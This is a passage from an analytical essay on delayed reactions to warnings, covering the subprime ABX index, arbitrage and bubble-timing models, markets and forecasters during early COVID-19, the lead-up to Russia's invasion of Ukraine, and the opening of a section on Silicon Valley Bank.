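The ABX's lag is weaker evidence against efficient markets than EntreMed's, because new information arrived before the ABX fell. House prices began falling in the third quarter of 2006, but traders couldn't see this in the main price index until the end of the year. The share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments rose from 11.5% to 13.3% during 2006. The ABX fell within weeks or months of those figures. Its stability earlier in 2006 is harder to explain, since annual house-price growth had already slowed to single digits from the record pace of the previous two years.

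This also complicates Gorton's account, which relies on examples and professional experience rather than statistical tests. The index existed for a year without setting anything off, so its launch was not the trigger. The trigger was more likely bad housing data reaching a market that now had a price everyone could watch.

The index showed roughly what subprime risk was worth, but not who owned it. Banks had put mortgage bonds into new bundles and sold slices of those. Gorton uses a deliberately simple example to show how hard it was to trace the risk through these layers. A bond deal built on one $100 mortgage has a junior slice that absorbs the first $20 of losses and a senior slice of $80. A second deal buys the senior slice and divides it into a junior slice of $15 and a senior slice of $65.

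If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers $70, the loss is $30. The first junior slice absorbs $20 and the second absorbs $10, so the owner of the $65 slice loses nothing. If the lender recovers only $50, that owner loses $15, or 23%. The slice's value depends on house prices, and the relationship is hard to calculate even with one mortgage. A real deal contained thousands of mortgages, and its buyers often could not find out what the underlying loans were.

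Lenders who could not tell which borrowers held the bad slices stopped lending to many of them, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run. In Gorton's view, falling house prices do not explain the panic without this loss of information. By then, the ABX's prices had also drifted away from those of the bonds it was supposed to track, so a low reading was no longer a reliable estimate of losses.

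### Why the people who saw it did not correct the price

The efficient market hypothesis depends on informed traders betting against a wrong price until they correct it. This is called arbitrage, which in textbooks means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, without taking any risk or putting up any money.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how a trader can lose money on a correct bet by running out of cash. Suppose the same German government bond contract costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. The prices must eventually meet, so the trader is certain to make 5,000 marks if they can hold the position until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000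 marks. A trader who can't pay has to close the position at a loss, even though the trade now offers a larger profit than before.

Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money. Their clients can't easily judge the strategy, so they judge the results, and they may withdraw after a loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that starts with *F* and earns a gross return *x* (0.9 means a 10% loss) has

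F × (ax + 1 − a)

to invest in the next period, where *a* is how strongly clients react. If *a* is 3, a 10% loss leaves the fund 30% smaller: 10% from the loss itself and 20% from withdrawals. Arbitrageurs therefore have least money when prices are most wrong, and the fear of this makes them cautious from the start.

Housing was especially hard to bet against. Cheng and colleagues note that repeated attempts to create markets for hedging house prices had failed to attract enough traders. Before the ABX, pessimists had few good ways to make prices reflect their view.

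### Waiting for the others

Informed traders can let a bubble grow even when they have enough money between them to end it, as Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) show in a model in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Abreu and Brunnermeier had in mind fund managers like Stanley Druckenmiller, who kept his internet shares although he knew they were overpriced. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said after the crash of 2000. Another manager, Julian Robertson, refused to buy such shares, and his fund closed because its returns could not keep up.

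In the model, enthusiastic buyers push the price up faster than is justified from some unknown date onward. Informed traders discover this one after another, at a steady rate, over a window of length η (eta). Nobody knows his or her place in the line. A trader who has just found out may be the first or the last. Each waits for a time τ (tau) before selling, and the price breaks once a share κ (kappa) of them has sold. The trader who completes that share learns of the problem at ηκ and sells τ later, so

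time from first discovery to crash = ηκ + τ.

Suppose informed traders learn of the bubble at a steady rate over 24 months, each sells 6 months after learning of it, and the price crashes once 30% have sold. Enough traders to cause the crash know about the bubble after 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 months, but the crash comes 6 months later, at 13.2 months, when 55% know. If the news spread twice as fast, the crash would come after 9.6 months. If it spread at the original speed but half the traders had to sell, the crash would come after 18 months.

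Why wait at all? While the bubble lasts, a trader who sells gives up the extra growth. Write *g* for the growth rate of the price, *r* for the safe interest rate, and β for the fraction of the price that would disappear in a crash. The best moment to sell is when the chance of a crash per month, *h*, rises to

h = (g − r) / β.

If the price grows 1% a month faster than safe savings and a crash would cut it by 20%, staying invested earns more on average as long as the chance of a crash is below 5% a month.

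If everyone knew the date when the overpricing began, the bubble could never start, because each trader would try to sell slightly before the rest and the others would anticipate that. It survives because the traders don't know when the others will sell. Levin (2006) explains in lecture notes on the model that even when all the traders know about the bubble, they don't yet know that all the others know. With these numbers, it would take 24 months for all of them to know about the bubble and 48 months for them to know that all the others know. The bubble never becomes common knowledge before it bursts. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002) call the danger of acting at a different time from one's peers synchronization risk.

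The example assumes a six-month wait, but in the full model the wait, τ, depends on the other quantities and can be much shorter. In the simplest version, the asset's true value grows at the safe interest rate once the bubble begins. If slow discovery adds 7.2 months to the delay (ηκ) and extra growth is 1% a month, traders would wait about eight days at most. A six-month wait requires either a much faster boom or overpricing that builds up more slowly. The delay from slow discovery does not depend on how long traders wait.

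Public news can shorten the delay, even if it contains nothing new about the asset, because it lets traders sell at the same time. Abreu and Brunnermeier also find that a failed sell-off temporarily strengthens a bubble. If many traders sell and the price holds, traders learn that fewer people than they thought had recognized the bubble, and those who sold buy back in.

The ABX fits part of this model, which assumes that traders can't see each other selling until the price collapses. A public index that falls when people buy insurance lets them see it sooner. But the model describes people who know a price is too high and are waiting for the right moment to sell. Most of the managers Cheng and colleagues studied don't seem to have known. They look more like the enthusiastic buyers who keep the bubble going, so only a much smaller group of skeptics would have been waiting to sell.

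## COVID-19, January to March 2020

Stock investors took about four weeks to react to the warnings about COVID-19, compared with about a year and a half for traders in subprime insurance to react to the warnings about mortgages. But an epidemic can grow more than twentyfold in four weeks.

On 20 January 2020 Chinese health authorities confirmed that a new coronavirus in Wuhan was spreading between people, according to the timeline in Ramelli and Wagner's *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency on 30 January. The S&P 500 rose 3% over the next 20 days, and it reached a record high on 19 February, as the economist Robert Shiller noted in Shine's *Understanding stock markets during pandemic*. On Sunday 23 February Italy put almost 50,000 people under strict lockdown, and US shares fell steeply from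 the next morning. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. By 23 March the S&P 500 had lost 34% of its value.

### What people could read in January

Gabriel Leung and Joseph Wu, two Hong Kong professors, held a press conference on 27 January. In their slides, *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak*, they estimated that about 44,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus and that the epidemic was doubling every 6.2 days. The WHO had reported only 2,798 confirmed cases worldwide. Leung and Wu warned that the virus might be "about to become a global epidemic" and called for drastic limits on movement, including school closures and working from home.

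Wu, Leung and Leung (2020) could not count infections in Wuhan directly, so they estimated them from the number of infected travelers abroad. They published the method on 31 January 2020 in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV*. About 19 million people lived in the area served by Wuhan's airport, and about 3,600 people flew abroad from it each day. A resident therefore had roughly a 1 in 5,200 chance of flying abroad on a given day, so one infected traveler a day implied about 5,200 infected people at home. They warned that without large-scale public health measures, outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable.

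The evidence date is therefore 27 January. A reader of the slides could have worked out how the virus would spread and why schools and offices might close. But Leung and Wu did not estimate how deadly it was, and they thought quick action might still contain it. *Financial markets and news about the coronavirus* (Mamaysky, 2020) cites a meeting on 31 January at which an expert from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, told some investors that the crisis would be surprisingly severe.

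### Companies with ties to China fell first

Ramelli and Wagner studied the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the US stock market by value. They split early 2020 into three periods called Incubation (2 to 17 January), Outbreak (20 January to 21 February) and Fever (24 February to 20 March). The average company's shares lost 39% over the three periods, and effectively all of it came in the Fever period.

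Some shares had moved earlier. Ramelli and Wagner measured each company's exposure to China by how often its annual report mentioned buying from or selling to the country. Over the Incubation and Outbreak periods combined, companies with any such ties returned 2.27 percentage points less than comparable companies without them. The effect was larger in the Outbreak period than in the Incubation period, when no company had yet discussed the virus on a call with investors. A US–China trade deal signed on 15 January probably doesn't explain the lower returns, since it should have helped companies that export to China.

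In the Fever period, ties to China no longer hurt companies, because the outbreak there was shrinking while cases in Europe and the United States rose quickly. Investors now worried about which companies could survive a recession. Companies with a lot of debt or little cash did worse than others in the same industry.

Company calls followed the same order. United Airlines was the first US company to discuss the virus on a call, on 22 January, two days after China confirmed human-to-human transmission. Ramelli and Wagner analyzed 2,736 calls from 20 January to 20 March. Until late February, analysts who brought up the virus were mostly concerned about international trade. After that, they also brought it up more often with companies that were short of cash. By the second week of March, almost every call covered the virus.

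Investors had noticed the virus by late January, so inattention alone can't explain why they stayed calm. They treated it as a problem for companies that did business with China.

### The superforecasters' 3%

Professional forecasters did no better. Superforecasters are people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate at predicting world events. On 20 February, a group of them gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks later, they saw no reason to change their estimate, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*.

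Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reported that on 13 March the superforecasters still saw only a 13% chance of more than 200,000 cases by 20 March, and an 86% chance of between 100,000 and 200,000. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases by 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that at this rate the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. But 7,000 was a one-day rise of about 6%, and eight days of 6% growth would have brought the total almost exactly to 200,000. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open, which had asked the public the same question, closed it as "More than 200,000" with a date of 19 March.

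The 3% is easier to defend than the 13%. On 20 February, most known cases were in China, where the outbreak was coming under control, and the United States had only 15. The answer also depended on how many people each country would test. And a single surprise can't prove that a low probability was wrong, which also applies to the 5% that bank analysts gave to a housing meltdown. By 13 March, however, the daily increase in known cases had grown from about 5,000 to 7,000, so a forecaster needed a reason to expect a slowdown.

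### Was the market late?

Shiller asked why share prices had not fallen soon after the WHO's declaration, if markets are supposed to look ahead. Davis, Liu and Sheng (2021) reply in *Stock Prices and Economic Activity in the Time of Coronavirus* that in early and even mid-February investors could reasonably expect modest damage. The WHO had declared five earlier emergencies since 2009, and none had caused a crash. No epidemic in the previous 120 years had affected US stocks as COVID-19 did, including the 1918 influenza, which killed Americans at about three times the rate that COVID-19 had by early 2021. Nor had Chinese stocks reacted this way to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a related virus. The 2020 recession was also much sharper than past epidemics suggested it would be.

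In Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew*, John Rekenthaler called investors "rationally wrong" because researchers predict dozens of events every year that never happen or hardly affect markets. On 5 February, the economist Scott Sumner leaned toward trusting the calm market over the disease experts. He later admitted on Econlib that this was a mistake, but still saw no way to know in advance when to trust experts over prices.

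Investors could have seen a weakness in these precedents by late January, when China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. It had not done that to any large city during SARS. Much of the economic damage in 2020 came from people staying at home, which investors could already see happening in Wuhan. Experience seems to have mattered too. Ramelli and Wagner cite research by Ru, Yang and Zou that found markets reacted faster and more strongly in countries that had suffered more from SARS. But many of those countries were also close to China, so their investors may simply have faced more danger.

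The level of the S&P 500 is a poor test of what investors believed. If they had seen a 10% chance of a 34% fall, the index should have dropped by only 3.4%, and good news about something else could have hidden that. Investors can insure against a crash by buying options that pay out if the index falls below a chosen level, and the price of those options should have moved much more than the index.

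Jackwerth (2020), in *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?*, used option prices to estimate how likely investors thought different future index levels were. He found no noticeable concern about the pandemic before 20 February, the first signs of it by 28 February, and a full reaction only on 16 March. That day's prices implied a chance of about 40% that the index would end the year somewhere around 1,500, less than half its February record. Investors' actual expectations were less gloomy, because people pay extra for protection against outcomes they dread. Financial firms bought protection in the four weeks before 16 March. Retail customers reacted later, buying most of theirs in the following month, when the market was already recovering.

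Option buyers may have been an exception. *Pandemic tail risk* (Breugem, Corvino and colleagues, 2024) looked at options on nine stock market sectors and found that crash insurance became more expensive from early February for the sectors where the fewest people could work from home. It concludes that investors foresaw the effects of social distancing. But the sector it ranks as most vulnerable, consumer staples, includes food retailers, which were among the best performers in March. If option buyers were predicting lockdowns, they got part of the prediction wrong.

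Volatility traders were slow to react even after the news turned bad. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, and traders use futures contracts to bet on its later level. These futures normally cost more than a neutral forecast would justify, because buyers use them as insurance. *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) compared futures prices with a statistical forecast based only on past values of the VIX.

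On 2 March, the futures contract that expired on 18 March traded at 26, while the forecast for that date was 30. On 12 March, the day after the WHO declared a pandemic, it traded at 58 against a forecast of 65. Anyone who bought the April contract at the end of February and held it through March would have doubled their money. Cheng's model is simple, but gaps of this kind had predicted returns fairly well since the futures began trading in 2004. He used only information available on each day, so hindsight is much less of a problem here than in arguments about February.

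Davis and colleagues therefore make a good case for how investors behaved in early February, but the calm in option prices up to 20 February and the slow rise of volatility futures in March are harder to justify. Davis and colleagues also calculate that the eventual crash was many times larger than a standard model implies, so share prices may have fallen too late and then too far.

The Italian lockdown triggered the fall of 24 February. Investors learned from it that the virus was spreading in Europe and that a rich democracy would confine people to their towns to stop it. EntreMed's jump, by contrast, followed a front-page story with no new findings. The fall then partly reinforced itself. Mamaysky analyzed about 106,000 Reuters articles about the virus and found that, until mid-March, lower prices one day tended to lead to gloomier news the next, which went with still lower prices.

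### Waiting for other people to worry

Shiller suggested that investors in early February doubted whether other investors and consumers were paying attention to the pandemic. This higher-order belief could keep prices up even if many people were privately worried. A fund manager who expected a disaster but thought nobody else would notice for months had little reason to sell at once. Such a manager would have been partly right about the public, since Google searches for "coronavirus" in the United States peaked at the end of January and then fell until late February.

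Shiller conjectured this after the fact, and Jackwerth's evidence counts against the simplest version of it. An investor who privately expected a pandemic could have bought options that insured against a crash until June or December, by which time everybody would have noticed the pandemic. If many investors had done so, those options would have become more expensive before 20 February.

But Shiller also thinks that most people can't judge scientific news for themselves, so they rely on how others respond to it. If so, they see that nobody else is alarmed and conclude that there is little to worry about, rather than hiding worries they already have.

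Bibb Latané and John Darley showed this effect in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, fed smoke into the room through a wall vent, and watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke. Only 10% reported it when they sat with two actors who noticed the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real students. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone should have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only 3 of 8 groups, or 38%.

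The students who stayed had decided that the smoke was steam, smog or vapor from the air conditioning. They did not say afterward that they had been too embarrassed to leave. In the groups of three, each student kept calm while trying to work out what was happening, and the others took his calm as a sign that they were safe.

A stock index at a record high could have reassured investors in much the same way, but markets should reward the first person to react more than a waiting room does. An investor who sells before everybody else can make a fortune, while a student who raises the alarm looks foolish if he is wrong and gains nothing if he is right. The experiment also involved small numbers of students and lasted only minutes, so it shows that calm can spread from person to person, but not that it did in February 2020.

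### How many doublings the delay cost

Investors' recognition lag was 28 days, from 27 January to 24 February. The United States declared its national emergency after 46 days. Ordinary people changed their behavior at about the same time, since visits to workplaces around the world began to drop only after 12 March. (Some governments were much faster. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all acted sooner than most other rich economies.)

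The number of doublings lost depends on how fast the virus was spreading, and researchers revised their estimates of that speed several times. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) reports doubling times of 2.3 to 7.4 days from 11 early studies. *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) estimates 2.3 to 3.3 days for the early epidemic in Wuhan.

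| Doubling time | Doublings in 28 days | Doublings in 46 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 days | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| 3.3 days | 8.5 | 13.9 |
| 6.2 days (Leung and Wu) | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 7.4 days | 3.8 | 6.2 |

At the growth rate Leung and Wu gave on the evidence date, the outbreak would have grown about 23-fold before stock investors reacted and about 170-fold before the national emergency. The faster estimates imply a million-fold increase in 46 days, which did not happen, because China's restrictions had slowed the epidemic there. The WHO's case count rose from 2,798 on 27 January to 125,288 on 12 March, or 5.5 doublings in 45 days. That count missed many infections and combines a shrinking outbreak in China with fast-growing ones elsewhere.

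In the month to 9 April, visits to workplaces in advanced economies fell by nearly half. If we treat early April as the worst of the first wave, investors had about six weeks to prepare, counting from 24 February, and the US government had less than four weeks from its emergency declaration.

### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether people should have predicted the pandemic. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, he accepts that the pandemic's scale was very hard to predict in mid-February, citing the superforecasters' 3% and the record stock market. But he argues that a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe was enough to justify quarantines and social distancing. Many people instead behaved as if the chance were zero until they had proof.

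The reasoning is a simple comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that preparing would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose a pandemic would cost a country $1 trillion, and preparations costing $10 billion would prevent a tenth of that loss. The preparations are worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 10%. If they would prevent half the loss, the threshold drops to 2%. A government could therefore think a pandemic probably won't happen and still be right to spend the money.

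Alexander illustrates the difference between a belief and a decision with a survey he ran on an internet forum about probability. Some regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope that future doctors could revive them. They gave this a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. The two groups gave similar odds but disagreed about whether a chance that small was worth paying for.

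He also praises the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave good advice even though her forecast was wrong. On 6 February she wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but she still urged readers to stock up on essential food and supplies.

The formula already accounts for the fact that preparing for a 10% risk will be wasted effort nine times out of ten, because it includes the full cost of preparing every time and the benefit only when disaster strikes. A more serious problem is that nobody knew *p*, *e* or *L* with any precision. That uncertainty matters less for cheap measures, such as ordering masks or planning for school closures, than for actually closing the schools. The superforecasters' 3% did not resolve it, because it was the chance of a particular number of reported cases by a particular day. A government deciding whether to prepare needed the chance of a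 disastrous pandemic at any time.

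## The Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

In the winter of 2021 to 2022, the United States and Britain publicly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. US officials estimated how many troops Russia could use and named Kyiv as a target. These warnings came from governments, unlike the early warnings about COVID-19, which came from scientists who had no power to act on them. French and German intelligence still doubted that Russia would invade, and so did Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

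Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russian-backed separatists had been fighting Ukrainian troops in the eastern region of Donbas ever since. In late 2021 people disagreed about whether Russia would go much further.

### What Washington and London disclosed

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and then withdrew most of them. News services reported unusual movements again in late October (Neely, 2022, *Financial market reactions to the Russian invasion of Ukraine*). By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near the border, and US officials had begun briefing Zelensky and European governments (OPB, 2022, *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings*).

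In December the *Washington Post* reported, from US intelligence briefings, that Russia had 70,000 troops in place and could deploy up to 175,000 for an offensive in early 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a question for amateur forecasters, opened on 10 December and cited the 175,000 figure, so the evidence date is 10 December at the latest.

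Anyone could check part of this, because Maxar, a US satellite company, released images of the build-up and people posted videos of the troops on social media. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) notes that satellite images also showed the support units an army needs to keep an invasion going.

The disclosures then became more specific. On 22 January the UK Foreign Office's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022) reported that Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian member of parliament, as the head of a puppet government. The next day the United States evacuated the families of its embassy staff. On 17 February Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council to expect missiles, bombs and cyberattacks, followed by ground troops, with Kyiv among the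 targets (PBS, *Blinken gives remarks at the U.N*, 2022). President Biden said a day later that he was "convinced" Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russian troops attacked on 24 February.

According to NDU Press (2023), all this was meant mainly to convince allies and secondarily to deter Moscow. It worked poorly at first. LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022) summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation that found only Britain and the Baltic states took the warnings of a full-scale war seriously.

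### What Kyiv, Paris and Berlin believed

Zelensky asked Biden in January to "calm down the messaging", and late that month he still considered the build-up psychological pressure. Ukrainian commanders did expect fighting in Donbas, but they took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion, partly because they thought the terrain there was bad for an offensive. As a result, Gustafson et al. report, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders on that front by 12 to 1 in the opening stages.

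French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said afterward that his analysts thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. Intelligence from allies changed their minds the evening before the invasion.

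Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to. Shortly before the invasion, he reportedly told the CIA director that it would not happen. Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when Russia invaded, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

### Discounting a warning because of its source

In 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, presented evidence to the Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded, and the evidence turned out to be wrong. Local 10's *UN council backs talk but no Russia pledge against invasion* (2022) reports that Blinken alluded to this in his own speech, saying "I am here today not to start a war, but to prevent one".

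It is reasonable to trust a source less after a mistake like that. How much less depends on how often the source would give the same warning if nothing were going to happen:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if war is coming ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't).

Suppose a reader thinks the chance of war is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that US officials would issue such a warning 80% of the time if war were coming. If they would issue it only 10% of the time otherwise, the warning multiplies the odds by 8, and the chance of war rises to 67%. A reader who remembers Iraq might put the false-alarm rate at 40%. The odds then only double, and the chance rises to 33%. So even someone who distrusted Washington a great deal should have become more worried. To ignore the warning completely, a reader would have to think that US officials were just as likely to give it whether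 or not war was coming. (The same arithmetic applies to distrust of AI company leaders' forecasts.)

The comparison with Iraq also had weaknesses that people could see at the time. Powell had described hidden weapons, whereas the Russian troops were visible in commercial photographs, which people could believe without trusting the CIA. But the photographs could not show what Putin intended, and for that the public had to rely on officials who would not reveal their sources. Britain declined to give evidence for its claim about Murayev, according to DW. A skeptic could therefore accept that the photographs were real and still think Russia was bluffing.

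Some people rejected analysis because of who had produced it. The commentator Richard Hanania, who put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February, recalled showing a friend a post by Dmitri Alperovitch, one of the most consistent forecasters of the war. The friend dismissed it because Alperovitch had ties to a security company involved in an earlier political controversy. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*, which quotes Hanania, also describes the opposite mistake, in which some of the people he argued with ignored his evidence because a skeptic they admired had "always been right".

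Officials also got dates wrong. They thought Russia would probably invade on 20 January, and Biden told allies the invasion could come on 16 February. Each time a date passed without an invasion, the next one became easier to dismiss.

### "Putin is not a fool"

Many doubters thought Putin would not order an invasion because it would be a terrible mistake for Russia. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and that Putin was no fool. Luttwak was right about the troops. French analysts also correctly judged the toll an invasion would take on Russia. By August 2023, US officials privately estimated 300,000 Russian casualties, including 120,000 dead.

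Gustafson and colleagues call the French error mirror imaging, or assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. The doubters needed to know how damaging Putin thought the war would be for Russia, and he seems to have expected a quick victory. So did Hanania and many US officials, who were right about the invasion but badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance. Their mistake may have helped them predict the invasion, since an analyst who expects a quick victory can more easily imagine someone starting the war.

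### The cost of raising the alarm

Zelensky also had a financial reason to play down the danger. In August 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that passing on the warnings would have cost $7 billion a month from the previous October. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Ukrainians who had not prepared criticized him angrily, and that some wrote they would have made different choices if they had been warned.

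At $7 billion a month, publicly warning of war from 10 December until the invasion would have cost about $18 billion. If the chance of war was 50%, that was worth paying only if the warning would have prevented more than about $35 billion of damage if war came. Zelensky thought a warning would increase the damage, because people would flee and leave the country easier to conquer. But he had an obvious interest in describing his decision as a strategy after the fact. Gustafson and colleagues found that he and his inner circle did not expect a full-scale invasion, so he may have both doubted that one was coming and worried about panic.

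His calm also gave others a reason to relax. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that Ukrainian leaders had said they saw no threat, according to a United Nations summary. Foreigners might well have assumed that the Ukrainian government knew best, much as the students in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment took their cue from people who stayed seated.

### How far prices moved

Investors reacted months before the invasion, whereas in July 1914 most stayed calm until shortly before the war. Prices of Ukraine's foreign-currency bonds began to fall sharply in mid-November 2021. On 17 January 2022 some Ukrainian government bonds fell by up to 4.6%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian bonds plunge amid Russia's military buildup*. Three days later, Oxford Economics' *Ukraine's sovereign Eurobonds are a bargain despite risks* (2022) advised clients to hold more of the bonds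 than usual, arguing that markets overestimated the risk of invasion.

*Investors Bet Ukraine-Russia War Will Be Averted* (Hirtenstein, 2022) reported that by 11 February investors were "piling into bets that there won't be a war". The ruble and the hryvnia, Ukraine's currency, had recovered somewhat. Foreigners had been selling 2 to 3 billion hryvnias of Ukrainian debt a week, but that week they sold only 0.4 billion, according to the Kyiv Post's *ICU Bond Market Insight* (2022). On the afternoon of 11 February, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that an invasion could begin at any time.

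The hryvnia lost about 10% of its value between 1 November and the invasion. Wheat prices hardly moved until the last week of February, although Ukraine is a major exporter. *An early warning system for emerging markets* (2024) looks back at the Russian stock index and finds that a statistical measure of uncertainty shifted three months and one month before the war. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) finds that European energy markets, including those in Hungary and the Czech Republic, also shifted before the invasion. But gas was scarce in Europe that winter for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much of the shift in energy markets was due to fear of war.

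On 24 February Russian shares lost almost $200 billion and Russian government debt lost about a third of its value (Ismail and Andrianova, 2022, *Investors suck nearly $200 billion out of Russian stocks during Ukraine invasion*). Neely reports that the ruble fell by about 30% between 21 and 28 February. Wheat prices rose about 14% that week and 45% by 8 March.

### Reading a probability from a price

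If traders expect one price in a war and another in peace, today's price should lie between the two. Write *p* for the chance of war. Leaving aside any extra payment for bearing risk,

price today = *p* × price if war + (1 − *p*) × price if peace.

Rearranging gives

*p* = (price today − price if peace) ÷ (price if war − price if peace).

The price investors pay to insure against a government failing to repay its debt implies a probability of default. For Russia, the implied chance of default within a year was 3% just before the war and 56% by 1 March, according to MSCI's *Russian Government Bond Market Flashes Distress* (2022). If traders thought Russia would certainly not default in peacetime and that a war would raise the chance to 56%, then the 3% figure implies they put the chance of war at about 5% (3 ÷ 56). That is very low for a week in which the US president had said he was convinced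 the invasion was coming.

But traders may not have expected war to do so much financial damage. On 28 February Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves held in their financial institutions, a much harsher response than they had made to the seizure of Crimea in 2014. If traders had expected a war to raise the chance of default to only 10%, the same 3% would imply a 30% chance of war. If they had been 89% sure of war, it would imply that they expected war to raise the chance of default to just 3.4%. We can't tell from the price alone whether traders doubted that war would happen or that it would matter much to Russia's creditors.

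A large price move on the day of the invasion doesn't prove that earlier prices were wrong, just as a fall in a company's shares when a drug trial fails doesn't prove that they were overpriced before. Even if traders had correctly put the chance of war at 70%, 30% of the move would still have come when war began. Wheat prices moved more in the second week than in the first, probably because investors had initially hoped for a short war. The "price if war" was changing, so an estimate of *p* depends on which day's price we use.

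### What the forecasting platforms said

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, directly estimated the chance of a Russian invasion in 2022. Their combined estimate rose as follows. The figures for 31 January and 2 February come from Astral Codex Ten and the rest from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

| Date | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% |
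| 18 January | 52% |
| 31 January | 44% |
| 2 February | 49% |
| 12 February | 65% |
| 19 February | 75% |
| 22 February | 89% |

Other platforms were slower. Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Insight Prediction, a market with nearly $400,000 of bets on the question, was at 78% on the eve of the war, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

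Metaculus users did far better here than the superforecasters had with COVID-19 cases, but the US and British governments had done much of the analysis for them. A smaller attack on new territory would also have counted as an invasion in the forecasting question. Once the war began, Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, but Russia never took the city.

### Was the invasion uncertain until the order?

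People who doubted the warnings can point out that Putin may not yet have decided to invade. The Intercept (2022), citing US intelligence officials, reported that the CIA thought through January that he was keeping his options open, and that US agencies became convinced only in February that he had decided. The officials would not say how they knew, and he may have made up his mind earlier. On 11 February, Sullivan still said that the United States did not claim "that a decision has been taken" (KUOW, *Russia could begin an invasion before the Olympics end, Biden adviser says*). The attack shocked even some of the Kremlin's foreign policy advisers.

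If this is right, nobody could have been sure in December, and 35% may have been a sensible forecast. Ukraine would also differ from the ozone case, because a ruler can call off a war, while chlorine destroys ozone whatever anybody decides. A warning may even help change the ruler's mind, and if the disclosures had deterred Putin, they would have looked like another American false alarm.

The uncertainty made even odds a reasonable estimate for investors in January, but it does little to excuse officials who ruled out an invasion. Pentagon analysts thought the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff required. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision" was needed. An army in that position can move within hours of an order, so a government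 that waits for proof of the decision has almost no time to prepare.

The United States and Britain used the time they had to plan sanctions and send weapons, including British anti-tank missiles that proved important in the fighting. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, had pressed for faster mobilization, but political obstacles held him back. Zelensky ordered a general mobilization on 24 February, about eleven weeks after the evidence date, when Russian troops were already advancing on Kyiv.

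## Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 because thousands of depositors decided, within about a day, to withdraw their money, whereas Russia's invasion of Ukraine had depended largely on one man's decision. SVB's financial statements had shown the underlying weakness four months earlier.

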